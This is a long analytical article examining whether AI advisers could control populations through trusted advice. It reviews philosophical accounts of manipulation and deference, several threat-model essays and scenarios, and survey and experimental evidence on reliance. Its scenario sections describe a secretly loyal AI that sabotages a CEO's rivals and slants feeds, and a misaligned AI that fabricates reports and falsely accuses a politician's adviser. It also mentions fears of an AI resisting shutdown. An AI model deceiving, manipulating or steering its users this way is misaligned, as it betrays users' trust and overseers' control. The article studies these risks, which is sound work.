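# Could AI control populations through trusted advice instead of force? The arguments and the evidence

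## Force, persuasion, manipulation and advice

Control through trusted advice is a hypothetical form of power in which someone decides what large numbers of people believe or do by changing the answers that widely used AI systems give, without threatening anyone. An AI adviser is a chatbot or assistant that people ask what is true or what to do. Steering means changing an adviser's answers to move its users towards a belief or action that someone else has chosen. The controller is the company, government or other party able to do this. Control, as a working definition, is the ability to choose what a population will believe or do. It is stronger than influence, which an advertiser has after winning over a few buyers. How much influence would amount to control is a separate and harder question.

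The idea has drawn attention partly because so many people now consult AI systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research to which more than 100 experts contributed, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 700 million, up from 200 million a year before.

### Force and persuasion

Force changes what people can do, or the consequences of doing it. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* distinguishes two types. Physical coercion determines how a person's body moves, as when someone pushes them to the floor or locks them in a cell. Volitional coercion usually works through threats, and the victim still acts. A robber who threatens to kill someone unless they hand over their money makes handing it over the only way to survive. Neither type requires the victim to change their mind. A citizen who pays a tax for fear of prison can still think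 the tax is unjust.

Threats are not always as easy to identify as in the robbery. A person who makes a threat proposes to make someone worse off, but the baseline for "worse off" can be disputed. Kiener retells an example from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a slave owner who beats a slave every morning proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for some act. This is an offer if the baseline is what normally happens, but a threat if the baseline is what morality requires. A similar dispute could arise over AI advisers. A government might pay a benefit only to people who followed an assistant's recommendations, and philosophers could argue about whether this was a threat or an offer. Either way, the government would be influencing people by changing the consequences of their choices, and it would hardly matter whether anyone trusted the assistant.

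Persuasion changes what people believe or want. Bengio and colleagues define it broadly as influence through communication without force or coercion, including rational argument, emotional appeals and appeals to authority. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) notes that some scholars count threats as persuasion while others count only rational argument. The paper uses the word for rational persuasion, manipulation and mixtures of the two. *Artificial Influence* (2023) defines AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intends it. Its example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, although Google did not want to convince him of that. Steering is narrower than persuasion in this sense, because someone has chosen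 the belief in advance.

### Advice and deference

An argument gives the listener something to check, but advice can succeed without this, as when a patient takes a tablet because the doctor said so. Deference is accepting a claim or following advice because of its source, without checking the reasons, and it is common in ordinary life. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, points to the doctors, lawyers and auditors whom people trust while understanding few or none of their reasons. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) also mentions the calculator, and says that people defer to another entity because they perceive it as more capable than themselves, a perception that may be mistaken.

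Arendt (1961), in *Between Past and Future*, called this kind of influence authority and distinguished it from both coercion and persuasion. She argued that rulers who resort to force have already lost their authority, and that rulers who argue have set it aside, since argument treats both parties as equals. (The safety report's definition doesn't separate the two, because it counts appeals to authority as persuasion.) Her subject was political authority, which demands obedience and rests on a hierarchy that both sides accept as rightful. The parallel with chatbots is limited, since they command nobody. It also fails in a way that matters for steering, because people in Arendt's account recognise the standing of whoever commands them, while the user of a steered adviser recognises the adviser's standing and may not know that a controller exists.

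Deference is often sensible. Lange sets out the usual defence, the track-record argument: if a source reliably outperforms a person, that person will be right more often by adopting its verdicts than by mixing in their own. Suppose an adviser is right nine times in ten and a user six times in ten. A user who overrules the adviser at every disagreement ends up right six times in ten, and has gained nothing from asking. Lange still rejects the view that an AI system's verdict should *replace* the user's own reasons, and would have it count as one weighty reason among them. Users should defer by default, on this account, but hold back when

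- the question lies outside the system's validated domain,
- the system shows bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or
- the user knows something that the system plausibly did not consider.

These are reasonable conditions, though three of the four ask users for evidence about the adviser that they may not have.

Steering undermines the track-record argument's assumption that an adviser's next answer comes from the same process as its earlier good ones. If a controller changes the adviser's answers on one subject but leaves its help with recipes and spreadsheets alone, its record stays good but is no longer evidence that its answers on that subject can be trusted. Lange uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of epistemic authority (roughly, standing as a source of knowledge), which requires an authority to be able *and prepared* to help a person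 reach their own goals in the matter. A steered adviser can fail to meet this definition, however able it is, because it may not be prepared to help.

### Where manipulation begins

Bengio and colleagues define manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. They add that researchers dispute how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) draws the line slightly differently. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, while manipulation deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. This definition of manipulation depends on what the influencer does rather than on what the target understands,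 as in Bengio and colleagues' definition.

Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) sorts most accounts into three families, which define manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Each has difficulty with some ordinary examples. If manipulation has to be hidden, nagging and guilt trips do not qualify, although people notice both and call them manipulative. Trickery accounts do not easily explain peer pressure, and pressure accounts leave out quiet misdirection.

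Noggle's own view, the mistake account, is that manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, an unwarranted emotion, or attention fixed on something that hardly matters. It may also be akrasia, acting against one's better judgement, which would cover a parent who knows a new phone is a bad idea but gives in to nagging. Pressure may not work through akrasia, however. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen denies that any set of necessary and sufficient conditions captures manipulation. He treats it as a cluster of features, with clear cases at the ends and no boundary between them.

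Some philosophers say that a manipulator must regard the belief or reason they induce as faulty, while others say that it must actually be faulty. On the first view, a government that sincerely believes its doctrine and has an adviser present it as plain fact may not be manipulating anyone. On the second, the answer depends on whether the doctrine is true, which can be difficult to establish.

Intent causes less trouble here than elsewhere in the debate about AI, because with steering the controller supplies the intention. The encyclopedia article discusses a harder case, in which an algorithm tries out variations of a website, keeps whatever raises engagement, and so arrives at tactics that would count as manipulation if a person had chosen them. Opinions differ on whether the algorithm is manipulating people, since it has no human-like intentions.

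### Four advisers

Suppose a town is about to vote on building an incinerator, and a resident asks an AI adviser whether it is a good idea.

**An adviser that lies** tells the resident that the plant will emit no pollution, when the controller knows this is false. This fails the safety report's test of honesty, leaves the resident without an understanding of what is going on, and produces a false belief, which is the plainest example of the mistake Noggle describes. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) defines rational persuasion as influence that appeals to people's rational faculties, including by giving them reasons, and concedes that someone might take this to allow false reasons. It replies that such cases are not obviously rational persuasion. The safety report avoids this loophole by including the word "honest" in its definition.

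**An adviser can say only true things and still omit half of the relevant facts.** This one mentions the jobs and the lower waste charges but leaves out the air-quality study. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* accepts that even rational persuasion can do harm when people lack important information, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that selecting accurate information may itself manipulate. On the mistake account it does so here, because the resident's attention has gone to the wrong things. But every answer omits something. A surgeon has to put either the 90% survival rate or the 10% fatality rate first, and patients respond differently to the two. Noggle replies that passengers in a crowded subway car will inevitably bump into one another, but that this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to shove a rival out of the door.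 So whether an omission manipulates seems to depend on its purpose, which the resident cannot tell from the answer. The definitions handle this adviser worst of the four, and a careful controller would probably choose this one.

*Artificial Influence* gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot companion what to have for dinner, and the chatbot names a restaurant that pays for "airtime". If the chatbot discloses the payment, the user can give the recommendation less weight, much as with any advertisement. Without disclosure, the user mistakes a paid placement for a judgement, and so is wrong about the reason for the advice even if the advice is good. Not everyone would call this manipulation, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes the line as blurry for personalised advertising in general.

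Suppose an adviser is honest and the resident simply believes it. It gives its best assessment, with the evidence on both sides. The resident reads the first line, which favours the incinerator, and votes for it. The vote comes from deference, which neither of the safety report's two definitions describes. The adviser has not manipulated the resident, but it has not rationally persuaded them either, at least on the stricter definition, because the resident never scrutinised the assessment. An adviser can earn such trust by being right, but it can also gain it through manipulation. One tactic on the encyclopedia's list of manipulations is to make a woman doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on the manipulator's advice.

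The four look much alike to a user, who asks a question, gets a plausible answer and believes it. Steering and manipulation overlap, but they are different. A health ministry could have an adviser recommend a vaccine, state openly that it had done so, and give its honest reasons. The ministry would be steering users, because it chose the outcome it wanted, but it would not be manipulating them. An argument about control therefore has to cover open, honest steering as well as deception.

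### What shapes a chatbot's answer

A controller can intervene at several points, because a chatbot's answer has several sources. Developers first collect and filter an enormous quantity of text, and pre-training on it gives a model its general information and associations. The model is less likely to have information that the filters remove. In post-training, developers shape the model's behaviour by training it further on selected examples and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, often according to the preferences of human raters. Bengio and colleagues describe pre-training as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and post-training as needing moderate computing power but a lot of labour. Changing the system prompt takes very little of either by comparison. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions in ordinary language, which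 the user normally does not see and the operator of the service can rewrite in an afternoon. Finally, many systems retrieve material from web searches or a company's database while answering, so the people who write or rank those sources also affect the answer. In the incinerator example, the same slant could come from missing studies in the training data, from raters who preferred cheerful answers, from a line in the system prompt, or from a search that returned the builder's press releases.

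### Units of measurement

Experiments on persuasion report their results mostly in two units. One is the percentage point, the difference between two percentages. If support for the incinerator rises from 40% to 50% of residents, it has risen by 10 percentage points, but by 25% of its starting level. Many studies also use percentage points for a scale on which people rate their agreement from 0 to 100. An average shift of 10 points on that scale might mean that everyone moved by 10, or that one person in ten moved from one end to the other and the rest didn't move, so it doesn't by itself show that the message converted a tenth of the audience.

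A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely answers are spread, and researchers use it to compare effects across different scales:

effect in SDs = (average with the message − average without it) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose residents' ratings have a standard deviation (SD) of 25 on the 0-to-100 scale, and a conversation raises the average from 50 to 55. The effect is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 SD. If the ratings follow a bell curve, that would move a resident from the median rating to one higher than about 58% of the town's. On a question where people agree closely, with an SD of 10, the same 5 points would be 0.5 SD.

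Research on propaganda and broadcasting often uses a third measure, the persuasion rate. This is the share of people a message persuades, out of those it reaches who did not already agree. If a broadcast reaches 1,000 people, 600 of whom already agree, and persuades 40 of the other 400, the persuasion rate is 10%, but support in the audience has grown by only 4 percentage points.

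## The argument, step by step, and the people who make it

No single writer sets out the whole case for control through trusted advice. Some focus on how much people will come to rely on AI, others on who might exploit that reliance, and most leave out steps that a sceptic would ask about. The argument assembled from their work has five premises.

1. Reliance: large numbers of people ask AI advisers what is true or what to do, and often defer to the answers.
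2. Steering: a controller can push the answers in a direction of its choosing, and can keep doing so.
3. Effect: steered answers change what users believe or do, and either the changes last or the adviser renews them before they fade.
4. Scale: across a population, these changes add up to control and not merely to influence.
5. Competition: rival advisers, news media, friends and personal experience do not cancel out the steering.

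The conclusion is that whoever steers widely trusted AI advisers could govern what a population believes and does without coercing anyone.

The claims about reliance, steering and effect are empirical. Researchers can test reliance with surveys and usage records, steering with audits of advisers' answers, and effect with experiments on people who read those answers. The claim about competition is empirical too, but whether it holds may depend on whether a country has a dozen rival assistants or a government that permits only one. The claim about scale is only partly empirical, because it also depends on how much influence counts as control.

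The conclusion needs all five steps. The argument would fail if people ignored AI advice, if no one could steer it, or if steered answers didn't change beliefs or behaviour. If a later step failed, a weaker conclusion would survive. Without scale, a controller would still have influence, perhaps enough to tip a close election. If competing sources protect people in open societies, the argument might still hold where a government can block those sources.

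A chain of five premises is also easier to believe than it should be. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, would have to give all five together only 0.8⁵, or about 33%. (They probably aren't independent, since people who rely heavily on an adviser are likely to be easier for it to influence, and that would raise the figure.)

Writers also disagree about who would steer. In one version, it is a human controller, such as a president or the head of an AI company. In another, the AI itself has goals that its developers did not intend, and steers its users towards them. In a third, people hand more and more decisions to AI, and society drifts to a place that no one chose. This last version drops the premise that someone is steering, and it is debatable whether the result would count as control.

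### From persuasion tools to the assistant bot

An early version of the argument dates from November 2020, two years before ChatGPT. In *Persuasion Tools*, a post he labelled as speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined software that would help people argue for whatever conclusion they liked. Some tools would test and target propaganda, some would select what people read or coach them on what to say next, and some would be chatbots that an owner could retrain to promote a government or an ideology. He expected these tools to improve slowly and defences to improve with them, leaving society somewhat worse at working out what is true, which he called "a deterioration of collective epistemology, but not a massive one". He thought this mattered because such a society would also be worse at noticing and solving its other problems, including dangerous AI.

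Kokotajlo described followers of many ideologies using the tools, partly to keep their fellow believers faithful, rather than control by one party. But he expected unequal access to the tools to leave fewer and stronger ideologies. His argument bears mainly on the effect premise.

In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes (2021) paid more attention to relationships. She doubted that a short exchange with an untrusted stranger could change much. Friends and partners probably have far more influence, but their time together is limited, and AI removes that limit. Barnes defined three kinds of system by what each would have to achieve with roughly half of the people who tried it.

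| System | What would count | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant bot | It is so reliable on everyday matters that a person turns to it for advice on questions they cannot check, and expects it to know better than their friends. They let it filter what they read, and find the product hard to leave. | 30% |
| Companion bot | After some months a person has an emotional bond with a persona made for them. It affects their opinions about as much as a fairly charismatic, opinionated partner would, and someone else can fully control the opinions it expresses. | 30% |
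| Highly competent persuasion | A person who knows that the AI may lie, manipulate them and show them fake videos talks to it for as long as they like. They then trust it above other sources for at least the next few days. | 15% |

Each probability is the chance that the system in question would be technically possible, with something like $100 million of extra effort, at least a year before AI could make strategic plans over a period of months. The probabilities are not estimates of whether such systems will ever exist. Barnes called them "very made-up numbers".

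The assistant bot matters most here. A user can find out whether a recipe worked or a train left on time, but will probably never find out whether a tax reform would have raised wages. If good answers to the first sort of question lead users to believe answers to the second, a controller who steers only the second can exploit the argument that a good track record justifies deference. Barnes also explains that an adviser need not permanently convince anyone in one conversation if people trust it more than other sources and return before the effect wears off.

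She listed many reasons for doubt. Humans evolved among others who wanted to manipulate them, so few easy tricks should be left to discover. Deliberate attempts at extreme manipulation, such as the American MKUltra programme, had little success. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. The propaganda studies she looked at found small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share, although most of them involved very little exposure. She suspected that past alarms about declining public reasoning had mostly been wrong, and guessed that the whole threat was perhaps a tenth the size of the more familiar threat of AI systems escaping human control.

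Barnes's central scenario for about 2026 had assistants that were "useful but obviously limited, and not obviously trustworthy". People trusted them above their friends on technical or "big picture" questions only in her pessimistic scenario, and only after ten years. AI has become competent faster than she expected. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, reported in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that some of the strongest engineers he had ever met were handing over almost all of their coding to AI. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, describes experiments with 6,923 people in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans in text, although that is easier than making a forewarned person trust the AI above everything else.

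The part of the definition about people remains uncertain. It requires half of all users to believe an assistant over a friend on things that neither can check, and to let it choose their news. Publicly available systems also still fall short of Barnes's marker for strategic planning, roughly the ability to do 90% of a chief executive's job. The order of events that she gave a 30% chance therefore looks more likely now than it did in 2021.

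### A human controller

Amodei makes the most sweeping version of the argument. He lists AI propaganda alongside autonomous weapons, surveillance and strategic advice as ways someone could seize or keep power. He says today's models already affect some people strongly, as in "AI psychosis" (cases in which chatbot users develop delusions) and romantic attachments to chatbots. He thinks much more powerful models that knew people's daily lives and influenced them for months or years would probably be capable of "essentially brainwashing many (most?) people into any desired ideology or attitude". A personal agent that spent years getting to know its user, and used that knowledge to shape all of the user's opinions, would in his view be far more powerful than TikTok, which many people fear as a channel for Chinese propaganda.

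He worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, then about democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies. He found it "somewhat awkward" to include AI companies. They lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but some reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. He writes that they could "use their AI products to brainwash their massive consumer user base", and suggests that they publicly commit to not manipulating opinion in their own favour.

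*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) quotes OpenAI's published rule that its assistant must never steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, and Anthropic's published statement that it does not want Claude to privilege Anthropic's interests. The paper reports that some AI systems still play down controversies about the companies that made them.

Amodei's inference from AI psychosis seems shaky. As far as anyone knows, nobody chose the delusions in those cases, whereas a controller would want to instill a particular belief. Barnes had already noticed this difference and thought implanting a specific belief would be much harder than producing one of the delusions that brain damage can cause, though she wondered whether beliefs about whom to trust might be an exception.

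The controller in Amodei's scenario also uses force. Propaganda keeps people loyal under "a level of repression that most populations would rebel against", so trusted advice supports a police state rather than replacing it. He comes closer to control without force when he suggests that surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country, with no clear moment when anyone could see what was happening. He says that nothing in the essay is meant to convey certainty or even likelihood. He also says that countermeasures would need comparably powerful AI.

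*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could help someone take power. Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who may refuse to cooperate, and AI systems could replace them. A few executives or officials might also gain exclusive access to superhuman persuasion and strategic planning. Or someone might build a secretly loyal AI that appears to serve the law and the public while advancing one party's interests. Much of the report concerns robots and military coups, and persuasion is only one of several capabilities it discusses. In an interview with Qureshi, Hadshar described a quieter outcome, in which elections, laws and the threat of strikes survive on paper but no longer restrain the people in power.

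*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025) is the most detailed story of this kind. Kastner wrote it for the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and scenarios, and he states four assumptions.

- Developers have learned how to give AI systems the goals they intend.
- Checking which goals a system has is harder than that, so nobody catches the plot in time.
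- One company in one country has a commanding lead.
- The head of that company is hungry for power and takes the opportunity when it comes.

Kastner admits that the first two are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is hard to see how its developers could be sure they gave it the right ones.

The story begins in 2027, when the head of a fictional company, OpenBrain, fears that the government will push him aside, so he arranges for the company's future AI systems to be secretly loyal to him. The government then sets up an oversight committee and removes his special access, but by now this makes little difference. The committee uses the AI, and when some members think of grabbing more power, the AI talks them out of it. In 2028 the AI and the committee lobby for a single national project, and the president uses emergency powers to shut down the rival projects.

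After that, the chief executive gains much of his power through the AI's advice. Ambitious people everywhere have begun to leave some decisions to the AI. It helps all of them, but it helps him and his allies more, and it occasionally sabotages a rival at a pivotal moment. It writes his speeches and runs most social media feeds, where it quietly promotes favourable stories about him. A politician with close ties to him wins the presidency and appoints him special adviser, and the chief executive gradually replaces the other advisers with people loyal to him. He could probably have mounted a coup, but he doesn't need one to end up like a Japanese shogun, ruling behind an emperor who has the title but no power.

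The AI Futures Project team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%, assuming AI does not itself take over. Those figures cover any route to dictatorship, including military ones. A scenario can show how the premises might fit together, but it gives no evidence that they are true. In this one, the competition premise holds only because a president closes the rivals down by law, so the scenario relies partly on state coercion.

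A reader could also reasonably doubt that slightly better speeches and slightly biased feeds could turn a businessman into a ruler. Kastner has replied that a superintelligence could place such nudges all over the internet and tailor each one to its recipient. He also thinks a government sufficiently worried about secret loyalties should be able to prevent them, more easily than it could prevent an AI from developing bad goals of its own.

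### A misaligned AI, and advice to leaders

Kastner points out that a chief executive using a loyal AI looks, from the outside, just like an AI using a chief executive. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, an essay from early 2026, examines the second case. It argues that people are wrong to picture persuasion as a salesman's pitch, because a leader will usually have good reason to trust a highly capable AI, whose advice will usually have been right.

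The essay's example is a busy politician who once dismissed an AI's concerns about an infrastructure bill. The state then spent $40 million on emergency repairs, the politician's approval rating collapsed, and the AI spent hours helping to limit the damage. Later the AI falsely reports that a long-standing human adviser is secretly working against the politician. The chief of staff has noticed that this adviser is often absent. A think-tank report that AI fabricated shows that the adviser's foreign policy has gone badly, and angry emails arrive from constituents, some of them synthetic. When the politician asks for counterarguments, the AI supplies the weakest ones available. The false claim looks no different from the many surprising but true things the AI has said before.

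The author doesn't think an AI could convince anyone that 1 + 1 = 3, or that it would need to. Competition adds to the pressure to trust AI advice without checking it, since a leader who checks everything will move more slowly than rivals who don't. The essay cites the US defence secretary's announcement that Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network, and a general's remark that he and "Chat" had become close, as evidence that officials have already begun to rely on AI. These examples show that officials use AI, but not that they defer to it.

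Steering a government's leaders makes the scale premise much easier to satisfy, because an AI would have to influence a few hundred people instead of many millions. But whoever steers the leaders controls the government, which then gets its way by the usual means, including police and courts, so the argument no longer shows that advice would replace force. The public might obey without having changed its mind about anything.

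One commenter objected that politicians already have misaligned advisers. Technical experts exaggerate the threats in their own fields or have political biases, and this has been a problem for democracies but not a fatal one. The author replied that such advisers could not influence many decision makers at once, and that decision makers still did nearly all the important thinking about whom to believe. An AI could advise all of them at once and also summarise the documents and conversations that might have revealed it was misleading them. The commenter accepted that leaders would be tempted to leave all strategy to such a capable AI, but thought "persuasion" was the wrong word for it. That seems right, because the politician in the example is mostly deferring to the AI, and a misaligned AI with only average skill at argument could still do a great deal of harm in that position.

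### Whether societies would resist

Kastner's chief executive and the politician's AI both meet remarkably little opposition. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* recounts its writer's argument with a friend who thought this was unrealistic, believing that there is "mostly an efficient market for power". In an efficient market, traders notice a bargain and compete for it until it is gone. The friend thought that people similarly push back when they see someone gaining power, or merely see strange things happening. In this view, societies adapt to threats, unlike software, which can be secure one minute and hacked the next.

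The writer answers that Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon managed it, so an AI could do the same by backing one or more human proxies and putting more effort into those who made progress. The writer responds to the objection that these men were lucky by pointing out that Lenin failed for years before a war gave him his opening, and that an AI could wait as well. Lenin and Hitler also wrote about their plans years before carrying them out, which suggests that more than chance was involved.

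The examples show that resistance sometimes fails, but not how often, since the writer chose men who won and concedes that most people with such ambitions lose. They are also poor evidence for control without force, because all three men used a lot of it. The writer also observes that adults have been hard to convert and that religions have grown mostly through high birth rates, conquest and official adoption, which counts against the effect premise. The writer suggests starting with children.

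The friend's objection depends on people noticing that something is happening. It is stronger against a sudden bid for power than against years of slightly slanted advice, and weakest against drift, where there is no usurper to resist.

### Drift

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described drift to an audience of bankers and regulators in July 2025. When someone asked what kept him up at night, he named three fears, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). The first was that an enemy might get superintelligence first and misuse it, and the second was that an AI might refuse to let people turn it off. The third was drift. AI models might "kind of accidentally take over the world" by becoming so much a part of society, and so much smarter than people, that everyone had to rely on them without understanding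 them. He said that "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone", society could "just veer in a sort of strange direction".

Altman's short-term example was young people who say they cannot make any decision without telling ChatGPT everything that is going on, and who add, "I'm going to do whatever it says." He called this very common among the young but gave no figures. Even if ChatGPT gave better advice than any human therapist, he said, there was something "bad and dangerous" about people collectively deciding to live as an AI told them to.

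In the longer term, he imagined a US president who could not do better than follow the recommendations of a future "ChatGPT-7" but could not really understand them, and he imagined handing OpenAI over to it in the same way. Deferring to it "might be the right decision in any individual case", but a society that did so often enough would have moved much of its decision-making to a system it did not fully understand. So the track-record argument could be sound for each person who followed it and still produce an outcome that few of them would have chosen together.

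*Who's in Charge?* (2026) summarises a related idea, gradual disempowerment, in which people take less and less part in the economy and in culture, and so become less able to keep either in line with human values. Barnes suggested a more specific mechanism, in which a company that trains its assistant on customer feedback tends to get one that tells people what they want to hear and confirms what they already believe, even if nobody at the company is trying to persuade anyone.

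AI advice that reinforces what each person already believes would entrench existing differences, whereas everyone taking advice from the same few models might make people more alike. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) lists belief reinforcement, belief homogenisation and the concentration of power as three separate threats. The claim that AI advice causes opinion to drift is hard to test because the drift could run in either direction, so almost any change in public opinion could look like a case of it.

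Drift depends on reliance as much as the other versions do. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (2026) predicts that many people will "blindly defer" to assistants they see as far more intelligent than themselves. But in the same conversation at the Federal Reserve, Altman said that ChatGPT was, most of the time, a better diagnostician than most doctors, yet he would not want to entrust his own medical fate to it without a human doctor involved. Superior ability may not be enough to win deference, at least while people can still turn to a human expert.

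## Whether people trust and follow AI advice

Polls and usage records give a fairly good idea of how many people consult AI advisers. The other half of the reliance premise, that people often defer to the answers, is harder to test, because someone who acts on advice may have checked the reasons for it or might have done the same thing without it.

### Who asks, and about what

In February 2026, YouGov found that 63% of Americans had used AI but only 23% used it regularly. Harbath's *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* gives a higher figure, with 53% of American voters using an AI tool at least once a week. Daily use at work rose from 15% to 23% between April and November 2025, according to NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026).

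Much AI use has nothing to do with advice. Someone who has an assistant tidy up an email, for example, is not asking it what to believe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 20% of Americans use AI for medical advice and 15% for personal advice. Yet MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that half ask it for financial advice. The wording of the questions probably explains part of the gap, since it would be odd if more than twice as many people consulted AI about their savings as about their health.

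Age may matter too. Lake (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Gen Z and millennials are using ChatGPT*, reports Altman's view that older people use ChatGPT in place of Google, while people in their 20s and 30s use it as a life adviser. Altman called this a "gross oversimplification", and he was describing his own company's product.

Fewer people consult AI about politics. In a May 2026 Change Research poll of 1,892 people, reported in Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for friends, family or colleagues. In October, AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* found that 21% of adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue.

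Records of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, show what people did and not just what they expected to do. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* counts conversations mainly about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from a single week and counts any that touched on politics, policy or social issues, so its figure is much larger. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) also covers Election Day.

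| US Claude conversations | Period in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly about politics (Free Systems) | April and May | about 0.5% |
| Touching on politics, policy or social issues (Anthropic) | one week in early autumn | 5.75% |
| About elections or voting (Anthropic) | the same week | 0.51% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for (Anthropic) | the same week | about 0.01% |
| Touching on politics (Anthropic) | Election Day | about 10% |
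| About elections or voting (Anthropic) | Election Day | more than 5% |

In the autumn sample, only about one election conversation in fifty asked for a recommendation. That is strong evidence against the idea that voters already take instructions from chatbots. It is weaker evidence about how many people a controller could reach, because an adviser can leave something out to steer someone who only asks where two candidates stand on rent control. Claude's users may also differ from the public, since they mostly ask about business tasks and homework.

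Anthropic found that people were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests, such as judicial races and ballot measures. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Californian who turned to Claude because one race had 61 candidates. In Astral Codex Ten's *Use AI This Election*, the writer tells Claude his politics and favourite columnists, then asks for the candidates' policies in each race, the main differences between them and Claude's advice. This at least gives Claude his own values to work from. But voters probably know little about most low-profile contests and have few other sources to compare with the answer, so slanted advice would be most likely to sway their votes in these contests.

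Badouard (2026), in *IA, dis-moi pour qui voter*, asks how many French people will ask a chatbot on 18 April 2027, the day of the presidential first round, to choose their candidate based on their past months of conversation. Judging by the Claude figures, very few would, though that may soon change.

### Measuring deference

Psychologists usually study advice by having a participant answer a question, showing them an adviser's answer, and letting them answer again. When the answers are numbers, a simple ratio describes how far the participant moved:

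weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a resident guesses that the town's incinerator will cost £40 million. An AI adviser says £60 million, and the resident settles on £55 million. The weight on advice is (55 − 40) ÷ (60 − 40), or 0.75. A weight of 0 means the resident ignored the adviser, and a weight of 1 means they adopted its figure.

The same ratio is the fraction of any slant in the advice that carries over into the user's answer. If a controller raises the adviser's figure to £70 million and the resident still gives it a weight of 0.75, the resident's final answer rises from £55 million to £62.5 million. In practice, the weight might drop as the advice became less believable.

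A high weight is not a sign of gullibility. If the user's and adviser's errors are independent and neither leans in one direction, the most accurate mixture gives the advice a weight of

u² ÷ (u² + a²)

where u is the typical size of the user's errors and a that of the adviser's. For an adviser whose errors are half as large as the user's, this comes to 0.8, so the resident in the example trusted it slightly too little. The formula does not hold for a steered adviser, which does lean.

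Weight on advice also doesn't distinguish deference from persuasion. A resident who read the adviser's cost breakdown and found it convincing could score 0.75, and so could one who never looked at it. One way to separate the two is to give the advice without reasons. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared full conversations with a bare statement of which answer the assistant thought correct. The conversations influenced people substantially more, which suggests that the assistant's influence came partly from what it said and not only from its being the source.

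Their main experiments tested whether people notice a bad adviser. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, which the researchers picked because people find them hard. Students in a trial run averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant, for up to five minutes each, and answered again. The assistant always argued for the right answer with some participants and always for the wrong answer with others.

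When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they trusted the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, and the one that was always right did no better, at 38%. Reliance tended to start high and fell only when people saw evidence of errors. In the fourth experiment, participants received feedback and trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human ones 65%.

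Jones and colleagues' findings partly support Barnes's account of an assistant bot that earns trust on questions people can check and then uses it on questions they can't. People judge an adviser well when they get quick feedback and badly when they don't, and political questions rarely have answers that people can check. But a controller would most need trust earned on one kind of question, such as recipes, to carry over to another, such as tax policy. The experiments don't test this, because all their questions were of the same general kind.

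### A trial of personal advice

Getting a reasoning puzzle wrong has no consequences for people's lives. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) studied advice that people could act on in their own lives. The researchers, mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, recruited 2,302 people to represent the British population and had each talk to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. The researchers randomly varied whether the model had safety-oriented instructions, suggested specific actions, and had the person's details. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of participants came back and reported what they had done.

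Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice. Giving the model their personal details raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. More than 60% said they had followed even advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, although most people had brought fairly minor problems. People were also somewhat more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they weren't only hearing their own plans repeated.

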